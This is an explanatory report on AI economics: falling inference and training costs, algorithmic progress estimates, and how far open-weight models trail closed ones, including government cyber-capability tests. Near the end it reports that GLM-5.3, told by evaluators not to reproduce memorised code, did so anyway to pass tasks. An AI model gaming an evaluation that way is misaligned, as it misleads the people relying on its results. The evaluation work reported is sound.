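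METR later built the cost limit into a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, from July 2026, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already fast version.

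GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, from spring 2026, made gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was about $3,300. So what agents could do at a competitive price grew in under a year, on this task at least. That horizon was still small next to the roughly $250,000 of human effort that went into the contest, though the human figure is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. METR hadn't yet tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and Anthropic says that Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps for similar performance.

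### Which causes can run out

Shrinking margins are the first source of price cuts to end because, as Gundlach and colleagues wrote in their earlier article, price cuts caused by competition stop once prices reach the competitive level. OpenAI can't cut Luna's price by 80% many more times unless its costs fall. On the AIME test, the full rate of price decline, 11.7-fold a year, would cut the cost of a $100 job to 74 cents after two years. At the open-weight rate of 4.7-fold a year, which excludes the effect of shrinking margins, the job would cost about $4.60.

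The savings from shorter answers are limited too. In the example from Epoch AI's price study, Luna answers GPQA questions for 0.04 cents each. Even at Luna's reduced price, that buys only about 330 written tokens, and it also has to cover the cost of reading the question. Shorter reasoning has already delivered most of its possible savings at that score, so further price falls will have to come mainly from cheaper tokens. Those savings have limits as well, because software can't keep chips busy more than 100% of the time, and distillation stops helping once models become too small to be capable enough.

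Chips could keep improving after the other savings run out, but slowly. If hardware getting 30% cheaper a year were the only remaining gain, the price of a given capability would halve about every two years. When the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, it halves every four or five months. New designs, such as models that write many tokens at once, could delay the slowdown. So could AI systems that find savings in their own software, as Sol did.

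The first model to reach a new level of capability is usually large and wordy, so later models can match it at a lower price by being smaller and more concise. This may be part of the reason Epoch AI found prices falling fastest for newly reached levels. These savings are limited, so a forecast for one capability should assume that its price will fall more slowly over time, even if the average decline across all levels stays fast.

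The cost of running the best models can't keep rising indefinitely. If it rises 3-fold a year, a $1 task will cost $27 after three years, which many customers might accept. If it rises 18-fold a year, the same task will cost more than $5,800, and most customers would have switched to a cheaper model long before then.

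## Training costs: lower for a given capability, higher at the frontier

Training costs, like running costs, follow two different trends. The least a developer has to spend to train a model that matches an existing score falls every year, while the amount a leading company spends to beat every existing score rises every year. People who say that training is getting cheaper usually mean the first trend, and those who say it is getting ruinously expensive mean the second.

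Suppose a frontier model costs $100 million to train today. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, and the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. Better methods also cut the compute needed to reach a given score, perhaps threefold a year, though researchers dispute that number. Cheaper chips and better methods together would make a known capability about 4.5 times cheaper to reproduce each year (1.49 × 3). If all these rates held, the costs would move apart like this:

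| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching today's model | $100 million | $22 million | $5 million | $1.1 million |
| Training the newest frontier model | $100 million | $350 million | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion |

### What companies spend to stay at the frontier

The 3.5-fold figure fits the other trends that Epoch AI measures. Compute for training frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Five times the compute on chips with 1.49 times the performance per dollar costs about 3.4 times as much. The match is rough, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and Epoch AI's range for compute growth is 4- to 6-fold a year.

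An older estimate from Epoch AI puts cost growth lower, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It counts the energy and the share of the chips' purchase price that the final training run uses up. Over three years, 2.4-fold annual growth multiplies the cost by 14 and 3.5-fold growth by 43, so a forecast depends heavily on the rate used.

The final training run is also only part of a model's development cost. Epoch AI's older study covered the full cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, including experiments. Hardware made up 47–67% of that cost, research staff 29–49% and energy the remaining 2–6%.

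Company accounts show the wider cost better. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Josh You of Epoch AI. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing 3-fold a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which implies about $17 billion in 2025 at that growth rate.

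These totals include the cost of serving customers, which is the smaller part for Anthropic. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. About $2.4 billion went on serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training compute and $2.7 billion on inference. The categories don't match exactly, but training and research took 60% of compute spending in 2025 and about two-thirds in the first half of 2026.

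Anthropic launched new models on six dates in 2025. Dividing $4.1 billion among them gives nearly $700 million per launch. That figure is closer to the cost of keeping up than to the price of a training run, since much of the money went on experiments and on models that came out later.

### Chips for ever larger training runs

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly 6-fold growth in 2023. These figures from Epoch AI cover new chips, not all chips in use.

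Frontier training compute has been growing twice as fast as that. If both trends continued, the largest training run's share of each year's new computing power would double annually. A share of 1% now would reach 64% after six years, so either training runs must grow more slowly or chip production must speed up. Epoch AI doubts that production can speed up much without dramatic economic changes, because companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. But it estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so training runs can keep growing for a while as those developers take a larger share.

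The largest AI data centers are growing faster than chip sales. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to the merged SpaceX and xAI and has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

### Seven models compared

The figures below come from the table of models that Epoch AI published with its study of open-weight models. Few developers disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it and labels each entry by how sure it is.

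| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 141 |
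| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 used 3.6 times less training compute than GPT-4 and scores 22 points higher. It used 5.7 times less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eleven months earlier, and scores 6 points higher. DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 half a year later with 86 times less compute, the biggest ratio.

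The estimates could be well off. If the figures for GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5 were each wrong by as much as a factor of two, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 14. Even at 0.9, Kimi K2.5 would be a far better model for about the same compute.

Training compute also measures only part of what it takes to make a model. It leaves out failed runs, the many small experiments a developer needs to decide which big run to start, and the data, some of which companies buy from human experts at great expense.

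Distillation makes the ratios even harder to interpret. Suppose one developer spends 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a new model, and a second developer gets most of the same ability with 4 × 10²⁴ by training on that model's answers. The second developer used about an eighth as much compute, but nobody could have done it with so little before the first model existed. Developers seldom disclose how much of their training data came from other models, so the table can't be corrected for this.

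Unlike GPT-4, the other six models can also reason before they answer, so part of Kimi K2.5's 22-point advantage comes from using more compute at inference.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress in training

The threefold rate for better methods comes from an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls about 2.8-fold a year. The estimate covers only the pre-training of models released up to 2023.

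*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, compares this figure with two similar ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found about 3-fold. The essay argues that the agreement is a coincidence because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, while the other two figures are for training.

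The essay's objection to Epoch AI's number is that some improvements help larger models more. Say a new design is 5 times as efficient as the old one for a small model and 50 times as efficient for a large one. Developers adopt it in 2018 and then train larger and larger models until 2025, changing nothing else. Epoch AI's method would record an extra tenfold improvement over those seven years, about 39% a year, although the design stayed the same after 2018. Something like this happened when the field moved to the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

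Part of the objection to Amodei's number is that it is too big to be true, since four-fold a year for seven years is 16,000-fold. The essay suggests that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that the share of their theoretical speed it achieves drops from 60% to 40%, because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. If its engineers then get the share back to 60%, they have made training 1.5 times as efficient. An outsider who had already counted the extra chips at 60% would be counting that gain twice by adding it.

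Leaving out the Transformer itself and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data, the essay puts all improvements to the core learning method since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Its author admits to having no experience of training language models and to having written it quickly, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The best evidence in the essay is a comparison that anyone can check. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay offers a rough split:

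| Source of the saving | Times cheaper |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Software tuned to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| All four multiplied | 600 |

Excluding hardware gains, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below threefold a year, but GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, and progress may have been faster for large models.

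Companies know more about their own progress than outsiders do, but publish little about it. In November 2026 a slide from Anthropic's presentation to investors started an argument about this progress. It shows the company's "compute multiplier" for pre-training, measured on code, from July 2024 to October 2026. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown explained to investors that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute. Successive multipliers compound.

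Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, read the curve as showing accelerating progress. He wrote that the company could already retrain Mythos, the model behind its large jump in capability in the spring, with a fraction of the original compute, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa* (2026). But the vertical axis has no numbers, and a footnote describes the positions of the points as internal approximations for illustration only. Omar Khattab of MIT said the footnote left the chart with no content, while a former Anthropic employee called it routine legal wording. Even if the curve's shape is right, it gives no yearly rate without numbers. The more than fourfold gain in "compute efficiency" since early 2025 in Anthropic's offer documents measures revenue per unit of compute, not training efficiency.

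### Catch-up: matching a score that someone else has reached

All of these estimates measure how much the methods have improved. A government that wants to know how soon other developers can copy a capability needs a different number, the fall in the smallest amount of training compute that any model has used to reach a given score. Researchers call this catch-up progress. It should be faster than progress in the methods alone because it also includes gains from distillation, better data and knowing that something is possible.

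The training compute needed to reach a given score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index has fallen much faster than in the earlier example, by an estimated 16-fold a year at the median score level. This estimate comes from fitting a line to the models trained with the least compute at each score, using Epoch AI's compute estimates for 2023 to 2025. Averaging across score levels, with more weight on those with better data, gives nearly 60-fold. At 16-fold, and with chips getting cheaper as before, matching the $100 million model from the earlier example would cost about $4 million after a year instead of $22 million.

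Such numbers are hard to trust. In that calculation, the rates for single score levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Some levels have only two or three models on the line, and a large drop over a few weeks becomes an absurd yearly rate. DeepSeek-R1's eightfold saving over Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 93 days, which would be about 4,000-fold a year.

The choice of starting model matters as much. Catch-up looks very fast when measured from Grok 4 because xAI used an enormous amount of compute for the score it got. OpenAI's o3 had reached practically the same score three months earlier, but Epoch AI has no compute estimate for o3, so the calculation has to start from Grok 4. Catching up with an inefficient model is easier than catching up with an efficient one, and a single average doesn't show the difference.

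Newer models may also do better on benchmarks than in real use, and reasoning models move part of the cost from training to inference. Both effects make catch-up look faster than it is. The cost of matching an old score very probably falls more than threefold a year, but whether the rate is closer to 10-fold or 50-fold is unknown.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek made the most famous claim about cheap training. Its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 gives 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

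The arithmetic is correct, but according to the report, the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries, and it uses a rental price for the chips rather than what DeepSeek paid for its hardware. Buying the 2,048 chips used to train V3 at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure, although the chips can be reused to train other models.

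In September 2025 DeepSeek gave an even smaller number, $294,000, for turning V3 into the reasoning model R1. That covers only the added training. Including the cost of training V3, the total is about $5.9 million.

Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the previous June, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, DeepSeek's $5.6 million run cost about a fifth as much, half a year later. This is a quick fall, but not unheard of given the catch-up rates above. DeepSeek looks hundreds of times more efficient if the $5.6 million is compared with the billions that American companies spend on compute each year, but that sets the cost of one run against a year of spending.

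### More developers reach old levels, and leaders go further

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training on competition. It predates reasoning models and nearly all the figures above. Through the access effect, more developers can afford to reach a given capability. Through the performance effect, each developer can reach a higher capability for the same money. The richest developers also gain from better methods, so they may stay ahead while everyone else passes the levels the leaders reached earlier.

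At the rates in the first example, a model that cost $100 million to train last year costs $22 million now, so developers with budgets between those amounts can newly afford it. A leader that still has $100 million can train a model that would have cost about $450 million last year. If it also raises its budget 3.5-fold, as frontier developers have been doing, it can train one that would have cost nearly $1.6 billion.

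Epoch AI's table shows the access effect. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and OpenAI (with gpt-oss-120b) all released models trained with between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at most 28% of GPT-4's compute. Each of these models beat GPT-4 by at least 14 points, while no company had passed GPT-4 for almost a year after its release.

The hardware for this is no longer rare either. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI, or about 105,000 H100 equivalents. The first Colossus had roughly that many when it opened in September 2024. An H100 can do around 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the Horinger site achieved 40% of that speed, it could repeat GPT-4's training computation in about six days. On the same assumption, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's in about ten days.

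The performance effect also appears even among developers with small budgets. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used only 5% more compute than the May version of R1 and scored 4 points higher, though the margins of error overlap. The leading models also improved over this period. DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind o3 in May 2025, and Kimi K2.5 was 6 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026.

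The paper's assumption that the leaders stay ahead because they use more compute is harder to support. Epoch AI has no compute estimates for o3 or GPT-5.2. Grok 4 had the largest training run Epoch knows of, but it only tied with o3. A month later GPT-5 scored higher with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute, if the two speculative estimates are right. Spending much more than competitors may help a company mostly by letting it run more experiments. A finished model's FLOP count leaves out those experiments, and so does a law that bases its duties on training compute.

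The performance effect also does little to reduce the risk from a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level. If a model that can help someone build a weapon costs $100 million to train today and $5 million in two years, the leaders' newer models don't make the $5 million model any less useful for that. The newer models help only if their owners use the head start to find the danger and prepare for it, as Pilz, Heim and Brown recommended.

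## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The leading developers' head start over open-weight models matters most, because anyone with suitable hardware can use a capability once an open-weight model has it. The open-closed lag is the number of months since closed models first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. If the best open-weight model in June matches the level closed models first reached in February, the lag is four months.

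Most estimates made in 2026 put open-weight models three to seven months behind closed ones. The estimates differ because researchers test different skills, compare against different closed models and count from different dates.

### Epoch AI's day-by-day estimate

Epoch AI calculated its average lag of four months from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It repeated three steps for every day of that period:

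1. Take the open-weight model with the highest score among those already released.
2. Look back through the models that held the overall record, and find the last day on which the leader was not significantly better than this open model.
3. Count the days that have passed since then.

The lag is the average of the daily counts.

Epoch AI tested whether a leader was significantly better using the same resampled versions of its index that it used to calculate margins of error. An open model counts as having caught up with a former leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these versions.

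Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how much this rule matters. It scored 151.6, below both Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which took the lead in November, and GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), which took it in December and held it until 5 February. If Kimi K2.6 beats both in at least 5% of the refits, it counts as having caught up with GPT-5.2 Pro, and its lag on 21 April is 75 days. If the rule instead required a higher score outright, it would have caught up with neither, and its lag would be at least 154 days.

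Across the whole period, requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag from four months to six. Under the 5% rule, a model with few test results can also count as having caught up with a stronger one, partly because its range of plausible scores is wider.

The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. Both comparisons fit the six-month figure better than the four-month one, which is closer to the shortest lag that the test results allow.

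### Has the lag grown?

Open models seem to have lost ground since October 2025, but the evidence is thin. Epoch AI then put the lag at about three months for the period from January 2023. The unrounded figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3, and the current estimate of four months is well inside that range. The average gap was 7 points, with a range of 0 to 14, compared with 8 now.

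Epoch AI also changed its method. In October it plotted the best open and best closed scores over time, measured the time between the two lines at each score level, and averaged across those levels. The newer method averages over days instead. The two methods can give different answers for the same history, so a difference of half a month means little.

The older average also combines very different periods. Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, with DeepSeek-V2 scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126. But in the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lag was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

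Epoch AI suspected that its October data overstated the gap at the time, because it couldn't yet score some new open models. It expected one of them, gpt-oss-120b, to beat DeepSeek-R1, then the best open model on the index. In the May data, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, below R1's 142.2, but Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in July 2025, scored 145.8. So Epoch AI was probably right about the gap, though not about gpt-oss-120b. A shorter lag in 2025 would make the increase since then slightly larger, but still too small to distinguish from noise.

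### One open model, five lags

The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups soon compared it with older closed models. Their results show how much the measured lag depends on the test, since they all tested the same open model.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and looked up when a closed model had first reached GLM-5.2's score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured only hacking skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured both general and hacking skills in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

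| Evaluator | Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 4 |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| CAISI | 15 benchmarks in several fields | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 |

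Z.ai itself placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, which would mean a lag of three weeks to two months.

Each of AISI's 70 short tasks tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and 8 an expert. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the February models at all four levels.

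For the long attacks, AISI mainly used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April, didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't a frontier model for hacking even then.

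One failed step can end a long attack, so small differences in reliability compound. A model that completes each step 98% of the time finishes all 32 steps in about half of its runs. At 95%, it finishes in about a fifth. That may explain why the lag is longer on these tests, though AISI says it can't tell from its data whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. AISI also gives the result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

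CAISI combines its benchmarks using a simpler version of the ECI formula, which gives each task a difficulty but no slope. It then compares each open model with the closed models nearest to it in ability.

The time between closed-model releases limits how precise such comparisons can be. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out 73 days apart, so matching GLM-5.2 to one instead of the other changes the lag by that much. That accounts for the whole difference between AISI's two results.

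AISI and CAISI also measured the lag at release, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. If each new open model is three months behind at release and one comes out every two months, the average lag is four months. Epoch AI's method includes this waiting time because it measures the lag daily.

According to AISI, the gap between open and closed models in hacking ability has narrowed. Open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months in its internal tests, compared with 4 to 7 months now. But AISI warned that the result doesn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

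### Hacking tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The next two open models gave a partial answer. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The two governments' evaluators tested it together, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
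| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control of the program (of 41) | | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and awards partial credit for each stage of turning it into an attack. Kimi K3 earned about a third of the credit but never reached the last stage, which lets an attacker run any code they like. An average score can therefore make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is at the hardest stage. Small differences in the score may also be noise, since CAISI's report two weeks earlier had given GLM-5.2 21%.

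Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker who can retry needs only one success, and retries can be cheap with open models. AISI calculated that, at the developers' listed prices, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. About 70 DeepSeek runs would cost as much as one Opus run, though retries don't help if a model can't do one of the steps at all.

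The security firm Irregular also found that the models differed more in reliability over long tasks than in basic knowledge. According to its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every model it had publicly tested by the end of 2025 scored zero on its set of long attack scenarios. Closed models first solved some of these scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had solved some by the summer.

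The Decoder linked Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks to claims that Moonshot had used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused the company of distilling from Anthropic. A distilled model would learn least about subjects the other model refuses to discuss, and closed developers block many hacking requests. This is only a possible explanation, because Moonshot could also have put less effort into hacking skills.

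Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of extra safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, puts the model six to seven months behind the closed frontier. CAISI estimated a shorter lag of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

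Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. Barry's figure uses Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a version of the index for hacking built from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model turns a flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview made a major advance in that skill, so the index should show a large closed lead. Timing may also matter, because CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and Epoch AI published the Cyber ECI result on 16 October. A lag counted up to the present would have grown by a month in between even if neither side released anything.

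Other tests of GLM-5.3 disagree just as much. Anthropic found that it built working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, which suggests that the open model had almost caught up with the April jump. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. The second comparison shows the distance to the current frontier, because GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks newer than GLM-5.3, while Anthropic's comparison used a model from the spring.

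An open model can still do harm when it trails closed models by several months. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. The method worked for six releases and cost about $1,000 for each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Why the real lag may be longer

Open-weight models tend to trail closed models by more on private benchmarks than on public ones. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may train harder towards well-known public tests. CAISI found the same pattern in software engineering, using SWE-Bench Verified, a public bug-fixing test, and PortBench, a private test it wrote in which models rewrite a program in another programming language.

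| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 74% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 90% | 80% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 36 on PortBench, which is private. CAISI also found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had placed it above Opus 4.7 for coding. Contamination of the public test may not be the only reason the gaps differ. PortBench is also harder, so it is further from saturation. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but falls well behind it on PortBench, so some of the difference comes from what the tests measure.

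Public code can inflate a model's score when the model reproduces it from memory. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to do this, but it did so anyway. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). An evaluator who checked only the answers would have counted those runs as evidence of skill.

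The estimated lag may also be too low because closed developers don't always release their best models, and the ECI leaves out any model without enough public test results. For example, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in important software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

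The lag also depends on the start date. If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview, it did so four to five months later, counting from the limited release in April to late August, when Z.ai published the weights. Counting from 9 June, when Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class, the lag is only about eleven weeks. Even the April date leaves out the time Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it. Open developers can hold models back too, but Z.ai's delay was only two weeks.

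Evaluators who run many models with one standard setup may, however, slightly overstate the lag. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thinks its results slightly understate their abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

CAISI also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards when it tested their abilities, because refusals would have hidden what the models can do. Customers get the closed models with safeguards on, while the open model GLM-5.2 never refused to help on ten ExploitBench tasks. For someone who wants to build an attack, the gap in how much help open and closed models give may therefore be smaller than the gap in ability.

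### Models that fit on a home computer

The strongest open models need expensive servers. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, which take up about 118 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to 4 bits each. The best graphics cards for home computers have 24 or 32 gigabytes, so a model that fits on one has to be much smaller, and it trails the frontier by longer.

In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year of the frontier models' release.

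Epoch AI's May 2026 data allow a rough update. Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, as the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, which would take up about 18 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the index until OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. That is a lag of about ten months, so the 2025 finding still seemed to hold.

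The true lag is probably somewhat longer than ten months, because Qwen 3.5 Flash ran on Alibaba's servers, and compressing a model to fit on a home graphics card usually makes it less capable. Its score is also uncertain, with a 90% range from 141 to 151. But ten months is only about twice the lag of the largest open models.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026 a chart that circulated on Twitter seemed to show that open models would soon catch up completely with closed ones. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, reproduced it in *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026). Dborin measured the lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and found that it had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026.

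The forecast came closest to coming true in July. Kimi K3 scored higher on that index than every closed model released before Fable 5, so it was 37 days behind at launch, or 48 days counting to the planned release of its weights. In August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) also described GLM-5.3 as matching the leading public American models.

However, no open model had reached the frontier by 3 December. Anthropic and OpenAI had kept releasing stronger closed models, which still held the top two places on the ECI in late November.

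The straight-line projection assumed that open models would keep gaining at the same rate until they caught up. If the lag falls by a quarter of a month every month, open models have to make 1.25 months of closed-model progress each month. This is easier from behind, when developers can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers, but there is less to copy near the frontier. Extended past zero, the line would also put open models ahead of closed ones by a growing margin.

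Dborin didn't believe the forecast himself. He repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, and the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag had grown moderately on most of the tests, but in coding it had fallen from 15 months to one or two. The shrinking lag on the headline index therefore came largely from coding.

Other results also show that open models trail least in coding. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. By contrast, open models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's benchmark of IKEA furniture assembly, in which models must interpret photos of half-built furniture. Coding also has many public benchmarks to train towards, and GLM-5.2's results on PortBench suggest that part of the progress in coding doesn't carry over to unfamiliar programming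 work.

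## Which companies and countries release open-weight models

In 2026 more companies in more countries released strong open-weight models, but Chinese companies still made most of those that come close to the frontier, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Alibaba's Qwen models made up nearly half of all open-model downloads in one of the largest counts.

### The main developers in December 2026

The table lists one recent model for each main developer. The terms for most of the Chinese models come from *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). Those for Meta, Mistral and Amazon come from Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, news.at's *Mistral Large 4* and ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026).

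| Developer | Model | Weights released | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion parameters | by September 2026 | Alibaba's own |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro | April 2026 | MIT or similar |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | own; companies that sell access need an agreement |
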